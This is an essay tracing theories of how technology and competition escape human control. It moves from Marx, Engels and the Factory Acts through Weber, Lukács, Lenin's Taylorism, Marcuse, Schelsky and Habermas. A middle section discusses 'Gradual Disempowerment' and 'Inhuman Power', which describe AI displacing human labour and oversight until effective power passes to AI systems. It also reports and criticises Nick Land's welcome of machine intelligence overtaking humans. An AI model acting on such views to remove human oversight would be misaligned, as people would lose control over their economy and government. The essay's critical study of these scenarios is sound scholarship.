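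*Capital* had already accepted a weaker version of this argument. Marx called the factory rule book a "capitalistic caricature" of the regulation that large-scale cooperation requires. Some rules would remain after the owner left, but no owner would set them alone or profit from the fines. Engels likewise said he could come to terms with opponents who wanted to limit authority to what production makes inevitable. The disagreement is then about how much authority is inevitable, and using the word "despotism" assumes an answer without examining how the mill works.

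Winner discussed Engels's essay in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). He distinguished the claim that a technology requires a particular form of authority from the weaker claim that the technology is compatible with that form. Most evidence about factories and railways supports only the weaker claim. Managers have usually run them from the top, but that does not prove that they must be run that way. Winner thought the stronger claim held for the atomic bomb, which requires a strict chain of command. He also noted that Engels's position is hard to reconcile with *Capital*, where Marx expected machinery to make the old hierarchy of specialised workers obsolete. He worried that appeals to practical necessity so easily silence arguments about democracy and justice. An employer who says the machinery leaves no choice should therefore have to show which alternatives it rules out.

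### Instructions from a screen

Later writers applied Marx's analysis of work to offices. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) reviews the tradition that began when Harry Braverman revived that analysis in the 1970s. Within this tradition, Richard Edwards used the term "technical control" for machinery and work flows designed to make sure that employers get the effort they pay for. The assembly line is the standard example, and the review describes how employers extended the method to clerical work through keystroke tracking and screen monitoring. The article is theoretical and surveys earlier research, so it does not measure how far such software determines what workers do.

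Unlike a power-loom, a keystroke counter records a worker's pace without setting it. A clerk can type slowly if she likes, but her pace depends on what a manager does with the number, so the economic reversal is present without the technical one. A program that opens the next insurance claim as soon as she closes the last is more like the loom, because she has to follow it. Even then, somebody chose the setting, and changing it may take less effort than changing the speed of a mill.

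People sometimes work quickly for reasons other than fear of the manager. Qin and Cheon describe Michael Burawoy's study of a machine shop, where workers turned their piece-rate quotas into a game and took satisfaction in beating them. They competed for bonuses and recognition, and the employer gained from the extra output without speeding up the machines.

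## Why the owner is compelled too: competition and the growth of capital

A mill owner can slow his looms, but he may lose the mill if his competitors keep theirs running fast. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels described owners as having lost control, comparing modern bourgeois society to a sorcerer "no longer able to control the powers of the nether world" that his own spells had called up. They were referring to the commercial crises that recurred every few years, when mills stood idle and workers went hungry because manufacturers had produced more than they could sell.

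The sorcerer's powers stand for the whole system of production and trade, which can fall into crisis without any machine malfunctioning. But the image doesn't explain what drives the process. Marx tried to explain that in *Capital* by asking what owners use money for and what happens to an owner who stops using it that way.

### Why making money has no natural stopping point

Marx contrasted a peasant with a merchant. The peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx wrote this as C–M–C, since a commodity is exchanged for money and the money for another commodity. The merchant starts with money, buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx wrote this as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment he called surplus-value.

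The peasant wanted clothes, and once he has them the transaction has served its purpose. The merchant has exchanged money for money, which would be pointless unless he ended up with more of it. But £110 is a limited sum just as £100 was, and his reason for increasing the £100 applies equally to the £110. The money ceases to be capital if he spends it on himself, and it stops growing if he locks it in a chest. Marx concluded that the movement of capital has no limit. He found a similar distinction in Aristotle, who separated managing a household, which needs only so much, from making money, which has no limit.

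*Capital Volume II*, which Engels published after Marx's death, describes how manufacturers add production between buying and selling. The manufacturer buys materials and hires workers, who make something worth more than what he bought, and he sells it. Marx held that the workers' labour, not the machines, adds the extra value.

Nothing in this prevents a merchant from deciding that he has enough and retiring. Marx answered that a person functions as a capitalist only so far as getting richer is his sole motive, and to that extent he is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". *Chapter 4*, from the University of Texas at Austin commentary on *Capital*, points out that Marx rarely mentions behaviour that might violate the logic of this role, such as preferring consumption to investment. Marx was entitled to define the role this way, but the definition can't show that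 anybody has to stay in it.

Marx also wrote that value passes from money to goods and back without getting lost, and so becomes an *automatisches Subjekt*. Ben Fowkes's 1976 translation has "automatic subject", while the older English version has only "automatically active character". In Hegel's philosophy a subject acts and develops, so Fowkes's phrase suggests that capital itself acts. Marx was at least half joking, since he went on to say that value has an "occult quality" and lays golden eggs. Value keeps moving only because merchants and manufacturers keep buying and selling.

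### An extra penny on each article

Competition holds owners to the role, which Marx illustrated with an example in chapter 12 of *Capital*. Suppose a worker makes 12 articles in a twelve-hour day. Materials and wear on tools come to 6 pence per article. The day's work adds 6 shillings of new value, or another 6 pence per article (a shilling is 12 pence), so each article sells for 12 pence. The owner pays the worker 5 shillings a day and keeps the remaining shilling.

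Then one owner finds a way to produce 24 articles a day. The materials for each still cost 6 pence, but the 6 shillings of new value are now spread over twice as many articles, so each contains 3 pence of it and is worth 9 pence. He would like to keep charging 12 pence, but he needs new customers to sell twice as many articles, so he charges 10 pence, which is still a penny more than each is worth. The extra pennies on 24 articles add up to 2 shillings, and his daily profit rises from 1 shilling to 3.

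The same figures show what happens to a rival who keeps the old method:

| Price of an article | Old method, 12 articles a day | New method, 24 articles a day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pence | gains 1 shilling | gains 7 shillings, if all 24 sell |
| 10 pence | loses 1 shilling | gains 3 shillings |
| 9 pence | loses 2 shillings | gains 1 shilling |

A rival who has to match the price of 10 pence loses money every day. He must adopt the new method or leave the trade, whether he is greedy, kind or fond of the old way of working. Once everyone has adopted it, the price falls to 9 pence and each owner again makes a shilling a day. The innovator has lost his advantage and can recover it only by innovating again. Marx called this a "coercive law of competition".

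Competition compels the owner only under certain conditions. A monopolist has no rival to match, and a patent may prevent a competitor from copying a new method, in which case he goes under. Marx also left out the price of new equipment, so his example covers only methods that are still cheaper once that price is included. Where wages are low enough, competition can keep a machine out, as with the stone-breaking machine that the English declined to use. An owner who gives up can also sell his mill and live on the proceeds, whereas a weaver without savings would go hungry.

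Owners may nevertheless all benefit from a result that none of them intends. When food and clothing get cheaper, wages can fall without leaving workers any worse fed. Marx calculated that if the daily wage falls from 5 shillings to 3 for this reason, the owner's share of the same day's work rises from 1 shilling to 3. A manufacturer who finds a cheaper way to make shirts can help lower wages in an ironworks without trying to. The class claim and the system claim can therefore both be true of the same mill, because its owner controls the workers but not market prices. How much he benefits depends on whether wages follow the cost of living. If workers keep their 5 shillings while prices fall, part of the gain goes to them.

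### What the Factory Acts could limit

The English Factory Acts are a good test of this compulsion, because they prohibited the long working hours that competition seemed to require. In 1837 the Oxford economist Nassau Senior calculated that mill owners earned their whole net profit in the last hour of an eleven-and-a-half-hour day, so a ten-hour day would leave them with no net profit. In 1847 Parliament passed a ten-hour limit for women and young people in textile mills. Marx, who ridiculed Senior's sums in *Capital*, wrote that from 1853 to 1860 the regulated industries grew wonderfully and their workers recovered physically and morally.

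Robert Gardner had shown at his Preston mills that an owner could cut an hour from the working day without losing output. Going much further alone was risky, and some owners said so. In 1863 twenty-six pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood's, asked the government for a law to limit children's work. They wrote that they deplored the evils of the trade but that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them.

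Marx reported their petition in a footnote and later added the case of Blackburn to it. Manufacturers there had agreed to shorten mill hours for a fixed period ending in 1871. The wealthier firms used the reduced output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The small employers then urged their workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

These owners had each lost control over working hours, because none could stop working children for long hours while the others continued. Together they still had control, since a law that applied to all of them removed the competitive disadvantage of stopping. A parliament may therefore be able to act even when competition leaves a single firm no choice.

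But the Acts left M–C–M′ intact, and owners responded by running their machines faster. Marx thought the laws also concentrated industry in fewer hands, because many small workshops had survived only by working people for unlimited hours. English laws also didn't apply to mills in other countries. Marx thought Parliament acted in 1847 partly because Tory landowners backed the workers' campaign. They wanted revenge on the manufacturers for the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had kept up the price of grain.

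### Postone, Camatte and Land

In Marx's example, the owners profit from a process they don't direct. Later writers treated that profit as incidental and the process itself as the ruling power.

In *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), the historian Moishe Postone used the term "treadmill effect" for the process that returns every owner in the example to where he began. Once a better method has spread, an hour's work yields more goods but no more value, so the whole trade has to produce faster just to stay in the same place. Postone thought this explained why a society could become enormously productive without its members working much less. The pressure comes from a standard of time that nobody chose, and it acts on owners as well as workers. Earlier Marxists had treated the working class as the "subject" of history, but Postone read Marx as giving that role to capital. On his reading,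 a free society would abolish proletarian labour rather than put the labourers in charge.

Postone wanted his theory to cover the Soviet Union as well as the West, so he argued that an administration could take over the market's role in the process. This weakens the explanation, because in chapter 12 the rival has to change his method when somebody else is selling at 10 pence. If a ministry sets the pace instead, it has made a decision, and one can ask why it didn't decide otherwise. Postone also relies on Marx's view that labour time determines value, which most economists reject.

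The French writer Jacques Camatte had gone further twenty years earlier, in *The Wandering of Humanity* (1973). Marx had distinguished the employer who takes over a craft as he finds it from the one who reorganises the work itself, as factory owners did. Camatte thought that capital had since reorganised life outside work too, until capital was the only community people had and dominated all of humanity, including owners. In his view, unions and workers' parties bargained over conditions within this community, which helped sustain it. He stopped expecting a revolution from the working class and urged people to abandon this way of life.

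Camatte adds that nobody might resist because people have grown up with wants and habits that suit the system, a reason found in neither M–C–M′ nor chapter 12. But he assumes that this process is nearly complete, while his own appeal needs readers who still want something else. His view also makes every reform look like one more adaptation to capital, yet a spinner who went home earlier because of the Factory Acts had gained something, even if her employer stayed in business.

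The English philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, welcomed what Camatte wanted to escape. His position, usually called right accelerationism, is that capitalism should go faster and that nobody should try to turn its technology to socialist ends. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must build itself from its enemy's resources. A year later, in "Meltdown", he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, calls Land's essay "The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence" (2014) perhaps the most prominent statement of this school.

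Land uses science fiction to describe positive feedback. Firms use profits to buy better machines, better machines bring higher profits, and each round makes the next one faster. Competition also favours whoever calculates best, so he expects machines to become more and more intelligent. Governments, unions and moral scruples restrain this process, but he expects that restraint to fail.

Land adds to Marx the claim that the process has a destination, but feedback alone doesn't give it one. A fire also grows by feedback, and it goes out when the fuel is gone. The Factory Acts are evidence against his assumption about restraints on the process, at least for the nineteenth century. To welcome the process, Land must also assume that more intelligence is worth having whatever happens to the people who made it, and nothing in his description of the process supports that.

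### When production no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable loss of control without using Marx's theory of value or sharing Land's enthusiasm. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well both because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because very little gets done without human work. If AI came to do most of that work more cheaply, people would no longer be necessary, and their votes, strikes and purchases would lose much of their force.

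Kulveit and colleagues take the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide it because a customer will pay, and the customer can pay mainly because her own work is useful to somebody. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. If AI replaced human labour, less money would go to workers, and production would depend less on what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A firm that insisted on close human oversight of its decisions would fall behind firms that let AI systems make them. It would be like Marx's rival facing a price of 10 pence, except that the new method would replace the manager's judgement as well as the weaver's manual work.

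Governments also depend on people for taxes and for soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lived on the profits of AI to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less reason to listen to citizens it doesn't tax. The government could share out the proceeds, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but lose their influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. This could happen even if every AI system did what somebody asked of it.

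A wage worker has some power as long as her employer needs her. A mill owner who can hold out against his weavers for fifty weeks still needs someone to run the looms after that. If the looms could run without workers, he could hold out indefinitely.

### Whether capital can do without living labour

*Inhuman Power* (2019), by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, explores this possibility from a Marxist perspective. Dyer-Witheford told Justie in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, an interview, that AI might erase Marx's border between living and dead labour. He expected a "slow tsunami" instead of sudden mass unemployment, with people taking whatever insecure service jobs remained and ending up as "a labor force without force". Capital had once driven people off the land and into factories, and now it would gradually discard them. Khreiche quotes the most extreme possibility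 in *Inhuman Power*, that general AI might make humanity "outdated hardware". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which is about rivalry between states and has no Marxist purpose, likewise describes capable AI agents as "turning capital into labor".

If only living labour adds value, however, an economy without workers has no source of profit. Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that where labour is close to zero, the surplus-value it produces must be too. Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021) defends Marx by arguing that human beings have causal powers that machines lack. But Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites an admission by Wright, a defender of the theory, that human and non-human work jointly cause any output. Wright also admitted that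 one could equally well calculate a surplus of corn or oil.

Workers would be no safer if Marx were right. Suppose a machine costing 2 shillings a day replaces the worker who earns 5 shillings in the chapter 12 example. At a price of 9 pence, the first owner to install it makes 4 shillings a day instead of 1. His rivals install it too, and the price falls towards 7 pence, which just covers the materials and the machine. On Marx's theory, a fully automated economy would have no profit, while most economists would expect a normal return on capital to survive. In both cases the worker has lost her job. Owners might have a common interest in keeping workers, but they may not be able to act on it. Wedgwood and the other potters had a common interest in shorter hours and couldn't act on it without a law.

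*Inhuman Power* and *Gradual Disempowerment* differ over who gains control. Dyer-Witheford says that the companies that direct AI, among them Google, Amazon and Baidu, build their commercial priorities into it. His suggestion of expropriating them fits this class claim. But he also says that capital is becoming autonomous from human beings, and if so, new managers would face the same competition as the old ones. Kulveit and colleagues think that effective power might pass to the AI systems, because people couldn't oversee so much work done so quickly. They doubt that owning capital would protect people for long, and cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

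Dyer-Witheford's political answer is refusal, and his examples include strikes by gig workers, protests by technology workers and movements against surveillance. By his own diagnosis, a campaign to ban a surveillance system is more promising than a strike, which works by withholding labour and so will achieve little if employers can do without it.

### Customers, oil states and resistance

A common objection to such scenarios is that an economy without wages has no customers. The Battleground's *the inhuman condition* (2023) uses the example of pizzas to argue that a huge increase in production is useless unless demand grows with it. But the article warns that a system that stops working on its own premises won't necessarily take a more rational course. M–C–M′ requires a buyer, who need not be a wage earner. A mine can sell ore to a steelworks that sells machinery back to the mine. Kulveit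 and colleagues imagine an economy that devotes almost all its activity to AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure. The pizza makers would go out of business, but other firms might continue to make money. Nobody has shown that such an economy could keep expanding with so few people consuming what it makes.

The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks, because Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and has remained a democracy. It was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that a state's history matters as well as its income. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to work, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither their taxes nor their work.

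Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out conflict. He argues that it includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society in its account slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who wrongly believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause an upheaval before the technology arrives.

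This is a good reason not to treat the scenario as a forecast, but the charge of determinism doesn't quite fit. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the pressure mainly to competition between firms and between states. They also consider why people might fail to notice and coordinate, and answer that companies profiting from AI would spend part of their growing wealth on influencing law and public opinion. They do propose restraints, including taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. But the more such rules cost, the stronger the incentive to evade them, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

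The Factory Acts lend Jedlička some support. Few factory workers had the vote in 1847, and the children in the mills could hardly have organised a strike, yet Parliament restrained their employers. The industry couldn't run without its workers, though. Pensions are a better test, because democracies pay them to millions of people whose labour no employer needs. That would be surprising if states looked after only the people they depended on. But pensioners can vote, and the workers whose taxes help pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves.

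## How rational method replaced the owner as the ruling power

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Political Writings* that offices run by rules were taking over everywhere, in factories and banks as much as in armies and political parties. In such an office, a clerk handles a pensioner's payment by comparing her file with a rule that neither of them wrote. Weber wrote the relevant essays in 1917 and 1918, when many Germans expected the wartime economy to turn into some form of socialism. Marx had attributed the machine's power over workers to its owner, but Weber thought the owner himself relied on an organisation and expected it to outlast him.

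### Why the office would outlast the owner

Weber called a lifeless machine "congealed spirit" because it gives solid form to somebody's thinking, which then determines how other people spend their working day. He believed that an organisation could also embody such thinking. A bureaucracy divides a task among specialised posts, sets what each may decide, and ranks them so that every official obeys the one above. Weber called this a "living machine". He had earlier said, in a Vienna debate excerpted in *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, that no machinery in the world worked as precisely or as cheaply as "this human machine". In a second extract, *Max Weber on Social Bureaucratization* (1909), he described each worker in a modern enterprise as a small cog who asks only whether he can become a bigger one.

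Bureaucracy binds its officials too. An official who thinks an order wrong may object, but if his superior insists, he is honour-bound to carry it out as though he agreed with it. Weber admired this discipline, which makes an office reliable and also allows it to carry out a policy that most of its staff think mistaken.

Once trained officials organise the supply of food, transport and money, nobody can remove them without interrupting it. Weber thought this was one reason Russian soldiers stayed so long in the trenches, since the apparatus that kept them there also fed them. Officials also know more than the people they serve. A monarch who wants to check his officials has to rely on reports from other officials, and Weber remarked that everything then "goes round in circles". Aristotle's master, who needs to know only how to give orders, would be in the same position.

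Owners have less freedom than they seem to. In a 1918 lecture on socialism, Weber said that competition ties a manufacturer to a maximum wage as inevitably as factory discipline ties the worker. But he still distinguished owners from officials. An entrepreneur, like a politician, fights for power and takes personal responsibility for how he uses it, and Weber thought that one with an official's mindset was useless. On his account, then, the owner is one of the few people who might still exercise control.

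This is partly why Weber expected socialism to make matters worse. Socialists complained that capitalism had separated workers from their tools. Weber agreed, but said the same thing had happened to people who had never worked in a factory. A medieval knight owned his horse and armour, while a modern soldier does not own the artillery. Scholars once bought their own books and instruments, but a laboratory assistant uses equipment that belongs to the state. Modern equipment is too large for each user to own, so the separation would continue under state ownership.

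Under state ownership, workers would also lose a possible ally, because they could no longer turn to the state for help in a dispute with their employer. The factory inspector Leonard Horner could check the mill owners because he did not work for them. If the state owned the mills, he and the mill managers would belong to one hierarchy. Weber compared the result to ancient Egypt, with better methods. He found that people in Prussia's state-run mines and railways lived much as those in large private firms did, but were less free.

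Weber's point about allies is sound, but he went too far in claiming that workers could not win any battle against a state bureaucracy. The British state took over the coal mines in 1947, and in 1972 the miners struck against the National Coal Board and won a large pay rise. They had an independent union, and the government had to face elections. Weber wanted a strong parliament that could question officials and verify their answers. If a parliament can control officials while private firms exist, it might also control them once those firms are gone, though this would be harder when everyone's livelihood depends on the same officials.

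### How society came to look like a machine with its own laws

György Lukács (1923), in *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat*, used Marx's economics to explain what Weber had described. Lukács had often visited Weber's house in Heidelberg before he became a communist, and in 1919 he served in Hungary's short-lived Soviet government.

His central term, reification, means that relations between people appear as relations between things with laws of their own. A weaver sees that a yard of cloth exchanges for less money than before, but she does not see the other people whose faster weaving may be the reason. She can use her knowledge of prices to her advantage, but she cannot change them by herself.

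Marx had described this appearance in the market for goods. Lukács asked what happens when a whole society lives by exchange and workers sell their ability to work by the hour. An employer who buys hours wants to know what each will yield, so he breaks the job into small operations, times them, and treats the worker's personal habits as sources of error. Lukács thought the newest methods of timing work reached into the worker's "soul", because they measured psychological traits separately from the person who had them.

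Calculation then spreads beyond the factory. A firm that has invested heavily in machines needs to predict what courts and tax officials will do. Lukács quoted Weber's description of the modern judge as an automatic machine: someone inserts the files and the fees at the top, and the judgment comes out at the bottom with more or less convincing reasons. The state and its officials' work come to resemble the firm and its factory work. Lukács thought journalism was the most grotesque case, because journalists sell their temperament and powers of expression whatever they believe.

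Lukács argued that people in such a society become spectators who work out what its laws will do to them and adjust, without trying to change the laws. He gave the example of an insurer, who calculates how many buildings will burn and sets the premium accordingly. But insurers can also use such calculations to help prevent fires. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a mill owner in Rhode Island, could not get a lower premium for making his mill safer from fire, so he founded a mutual company that rewarded precautions.

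Lukács also thought that an owner facing a new machine differs only in degree from a worker facing hers, because both adapt to something ready-made. This may be true of their outlook but not of their power, since only the owner can sell the mill.

Weber thought that bureaucracy spread because it worked better than any alternative. Lukács traced its spread to commodity exchange, so it could end with capitalism. Ancient Egypt is a problem for this view because it had bureaucracy and mass labour without a modern market. Lukács replied that Egypt's canal works remained isolated within a society that did not otherwise run on calculation. This explains why calculation spread further under capitalism, but not why it would retreat after capitalism ends.

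He saw that people calculate carefully within each part of the economy but nobody calculates how the parts fit together, which Weber's picture of an ever more rational order leaves out. The owners of a hundred mills may each know their costs to the farthing and still produce more cloth in total than anyone will buy. In a crisis the supposed iron laws prove to be a pretence, because the connections between the parts were always a matter of chance. This is a good description of the system claim that nobody directs the whole, even though people direct every part.

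Lukács expected the working class to take control once it understood that it had made the society that ruled it. In Hegel's language, workers would become the "identical subject-object" of history, both its maker and its product. In *Preface to the New Edition, 1967*, Lukács (1967) dismissed his earlier idea as an attempt to "out-Hegel Hegel". Even perfect self-knowledge among workers would not transform society on its own. Marx had made much the same objection to Hegel in 1844.

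Lukács also admitted in the preface that he had confused alienation with objectification, which he called a "fundamental and crude error". He now separated the two, as Marx had in 1844, and added that even speech objectifies thought, so no society could do without objectification. He thought the mistake had helped the book succeed because it let readers treat a social problem as an eternal part of the human condition. He had recanted before, and Baehrens notes that the preface also assesses his earlier self-criticisms, but he gave a reason for this admission that readers can check for themselves.

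The correction does not explain which conditions turn something people have made into a hostile power. Lukács blamed capitalism, and by the time his book appeared, a government that shared his view was running factories.

### What happened in the factory when the owners left

Marx never compared the same machine under different kinds of owner. The Russian Revolution allowed such a comparison, but a poor one, because war, hunger and dictatorship accompanied the change of ownership.

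The method was the "scientific management" of the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. Managers studied a job, timed its movements, chose the quickest way to do it, and told the worker exactly how to proceed. Taylor claimed that a labourer at Bethlehem Steel who had loaded 12½ tons of pig iron a day for $1.15 could load 47½ tons for $1.85. On those figures, the worker would earn about 60 per cent more, while the labour cost of a ton would fall from about 9 cents to 4. Historians have disputed his account, but it shows what the method offered employers. The method also moved knowledge of the job from the worker to the planning office.

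In April 1918 Vladimir Lenin, the head of the Soviet government, endorsed the study and teaching of Taylor's system in "The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government". He wrote that it combined the "refined brutality" of exploitation with great scientific achievements, which Russia must adopt. He also wanted to try piece-work, which pays by output. His endorsement was a smaller change of mind than Ohio State University's account suggests. The account notes that he had earlier called the system a "scientific system of sweating", but in 1914 he had already written that Taylor's methods were unintentionally preparing for a time when workers would organise production themselves.

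Lenin followed Marx in distinguishing machinery from its use by capital. If the harm came from the exploiter, a workers' state could remove him and still time work with a stopwatch. Lenin expected higher output to shorten the working day to six or seven hours, or even fewer.

But Lenin also argued that large-scale machine industry needs "unquestioning subordination to a single will". He wrote that this would resemble an orchestra following its conductor if the workers were perfectly disciplined, but might take the form of a dictatorship if they were not. He was defending a decree that gave individual railway managers unlimited powers at a time when transport was breaking down. Engels had allowed that a majority vote could settle how a mill or railway should run, and Lenin did not show why a single will was needed instead.

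The Soviet government nationalised large-scale industry in the summer of 1918, but timed work, piece rates and managers' orders continued after the private owners had gone. In the 1920s the poet and engineer Alexei Gastev ran a Central Institute of Labour in Moscow, where trainees learned to use a hammer by holding one that a machine moved. In 1935 newspapers celebrated the miner Alexei Stakhanov, who had reportedly cut 102 tons of coal in one shift, fourteen times his quota. Managers in many industries then raised the quotas of ordinary workers.

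The Soviet case therefore shows that machine discipline can exist without private owners, but not that the machines themselves produced it. Soviet planners bought equipment and factory designs from American firms, so workers received machines that engineers had developed for private employers. Braverman accordingly treated Soviet industry as an imitation of capitalist methods, which would mean that the revolution changed who owned the factories but not how they were designed.

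Soviet factory discipline was also weaker than the official campaigns implied. The historian Donald Filtzer argued in *Soviet Workers and Stalinist Industrialization* (1986) that workers kept considerable control over their pace because labour was scarce and managers needed to keep them. In 1940 the government made it a crime to leave a job without permission, which would have been unnecessary if machinery alone could keep workers in their jobs. Under private ownership, fear of unemployment had done much to keep them there, so ownership did make a difference, though not the one Lenin had promised.

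Many Marxists answered that the revolution had not abolished the owner. Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist who settled in Britain, argued in 1948 that the state had become the owner and that its leading officials acted together as a capitalist class. They competed with foreign powers in armaments, as mill owners compete in cloth, and this forced them to put investment ahead of consumption. Leon Trotsky had thought the officials were not a class, because they could neither sell the factories nor leave them to their children.

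Cliff's reply fits much of the evidence. Factory managers could not choose their targets, but Stalin's government could, and it raised the targets of the first Five-Year Plan after adopting it. Stalin said in 1931 that the country must catch up with the advanced economies in ten years or they would crush it. He therefore had power over Soviet workers, as the class claim requires, but he believed that rival countries left him little choice about how to use it.

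This reply creates a problem for Marx's theory, however. If "owner" means whoever commands the factory, the theory comes close to Weber's, which predicted that command would pass to officials. The two theories still differ on the remedy. If officials had become a new ruling class, workers could in principle replace them with people they elected. Russia's factory committees of 1917 began to try something similar, but they were too short-lived, and the economy too ruined, to show whether it could work. Weber, by contrast, wrote that a fully dominant bureaucracy had never disappeared unless the culture around it disappeared too. The Soviet party apparatus lost power within a few years around 1991, although many of its officials found posts in the successor states.

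### Whether domination is built into technical reason

By 1941 Marcuse was living in the United States and had seen the same industrial methods serve American business and Nazi Germany. In "Some Social Implications of Modern Technology" he described a man driving to a distant town. He picks his route from a map, the highway determines what he sees of the countryside, and signs show him where to stop and what to admire. Everything serves his safety and comfort, and he does best by following instructions. Marcuse argued that obedience had become reasonable. Unlike someone who resists an employer's order, a driver who ignores the signs can't appeal to his own judgement without looking foolish.

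Marcuse called this outlook technological rationality. A person who has it judges an action by how well it fits an existing apparatus and stops asking whether the apparatus deserves support. But in 1941 Marcuse still believed that technical methods could promote freedom as easily as authoritarian rule.

In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse argued that technology is not neutral and that domination is already present in the design of techniques. He observed that owners were turning into "bureaucrats in a corporate machine", so workers could no longer see whom to oppose, and that rising comfort gave them less reason to resist. In a lecture the same year, he disputed Weber's view of technical reason as calculation that could serve any purpose. He argued that such calculation is already directed at control, and that control over nature supplies the concepts and instruments for control over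 people.

The last step does not follow. A pump controls water without controlling people, and the formula for its pressure is the same in a hospital and a prison. Marcuse's argument is stronger when he writes about particular machines. The self-acting mule, for example, owed its form to the employers' wish to do without striking spinners. But evidence about one design does not show that a calculation of gear ratios already contains domination.

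Marcuse was unsure what followed from his argument. In places he expected a free society to develop a new technology, and even a science with different concepts of nature. Elsewhere he said that liberation depended on keeping the existing technical base, since only advanced industry could free people from toil. He also granted that a computer could serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well. These positions are hard to reconcile. If domination is part of the technical apparatus, a society that keeps the apparatus will keep the domination too. But if a computer can serve either administration, the domination must come partly from a source outside the technology.

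Separating science from design removes some of the difficulty. The laws of electricity are the same in every mill, but the designer decides whether a weaver can reach the switch that stops her loom. A different society could move the switch without discovering a different physics. Marcuse seems to have wanted a different science as well, but he never gave an example of what it would contain.

### Whether technical necessity leaves anything to decide

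The sociologist Helmut Schelsky, a conservative, gave the West German version of the idea in a 1961 lecture, "Man in Scientific Civilisation". He drew on Ellul but focused on the state. A modern government runs power supplies, transport, weapons and insurance. For each task, Schelsky argued, there is a best available method that experts can identify, and a government that ignores it will fail. If experts still disagreed, he thought, they did not yet know enough. In his view, politicians have less to decide as knowledge improves, until they merely carry out what the facts require. He called the result the technical state, in which nobody rules over anybody else and voters have little to vote about.

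A choice of road shows what is missing. Suppose engineers find three routes between two towns:

| Route | Cost | Journey | Houses demolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the village | 10 million | 20 minutes | 30 |
| Around the village | 14 million | 25 minutes | none |
| Along the river | 15 million | 26 minutes | 5 |

The engineers can reject the river route because the road around the village is better in every respect. They cannot choose between the other two routes by calculation alone. The route through the village saves 4 million and five minutes a journey, but thirty houses would be lost, and no further measurement will show how many minutes a house is worth. They could assign a value to a house, but someone would have to choose it. With better knowledge, people can rule out bad options, but they often still have to choose among good ones that benefit different people.

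Schelsky argued that means determine ends, because a technical possibility compels its own use. Austria later provided a counterexample. It finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in a 1978 referendum a narrow majority voted against ever switching it on. The money already spent put pressure on voters to approve the plant, but it did not compel them.

Weapons are a better case for him. A government that declines a new weapon may find that its rival has built it, which leaves the government with little choice. But that pressure comes from the rival's decision, just as the mill owner's came from a competitor who sold at 10 pence, and an agreement with the rival could remove it. Calling the pressure a technical necessity hides the fact that it comes from people with whom one might negotiate.

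### How far Habermas's reply succeeds

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas answered both Marcuse and the theorists of the technical state in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", an essay he wrote for Marcuse's seventieth birthday in 1968. He distinguished two kinds of action that Weber and Marcuse had treated as one. In technical action, which he also called work, a person uses knowledge of causes to reach a goal. In communication, people coordinate what they do through norms they understand and recognise as binding on them all.

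Technical action and communication differ in what happens when somebody breaks a rule. If a weaver sets the tension too high, the thread snaps, whatever anyone thinks about it. If she leaves at five when the rule book says six, the overseer fines her. The first rule depends on the properties of thread, while the second depends on people's willingness to recognise or enforce it, and they can ask whether it is justified. Technical action improves when people gain more control over things, and communication improves when they can discuss their norms without fear or pressure.

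Habermas first used the distinction against Marcuse. He borrowed from the social theorist Arnold Gehlen the idea that technology takes over the functions of the human body in sequence, starting with the work of hands and legs, then the body's energy, the senses, and finally the brain's control of movement. Wyatt's spinning machine and the steam engine fit the early part of this sequence. Habermas concluded that technical control belongs to the human species and that no single class or period invented it. He thought people could give it up only if they no longer had to work to live. Marcuse had hoped that people might treat nature as a partner rather than an object, but Habermas thought such a partnership belonged to communication and that people could not make shoes or electricity that way.

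Habermas then turned to the belief that technical progress determines politics. Nineteenth-century governments, he argued, could justify inequality by pointing to the market, where people supposedly exchanged equal values freely. Once states began to manage the economy, they could no longer claim that nobody was responsible for its results. They found a new justification in growth and stability, which they described as problems for experts. Citizens then had only to choose between teams of administrators. In Habermas's view, social interests still determined the direction and pace of technical progress, so technology had not taken over. The belief that it had was an ideology, a false picture that concealed these interests and protected the existing distribution of power.

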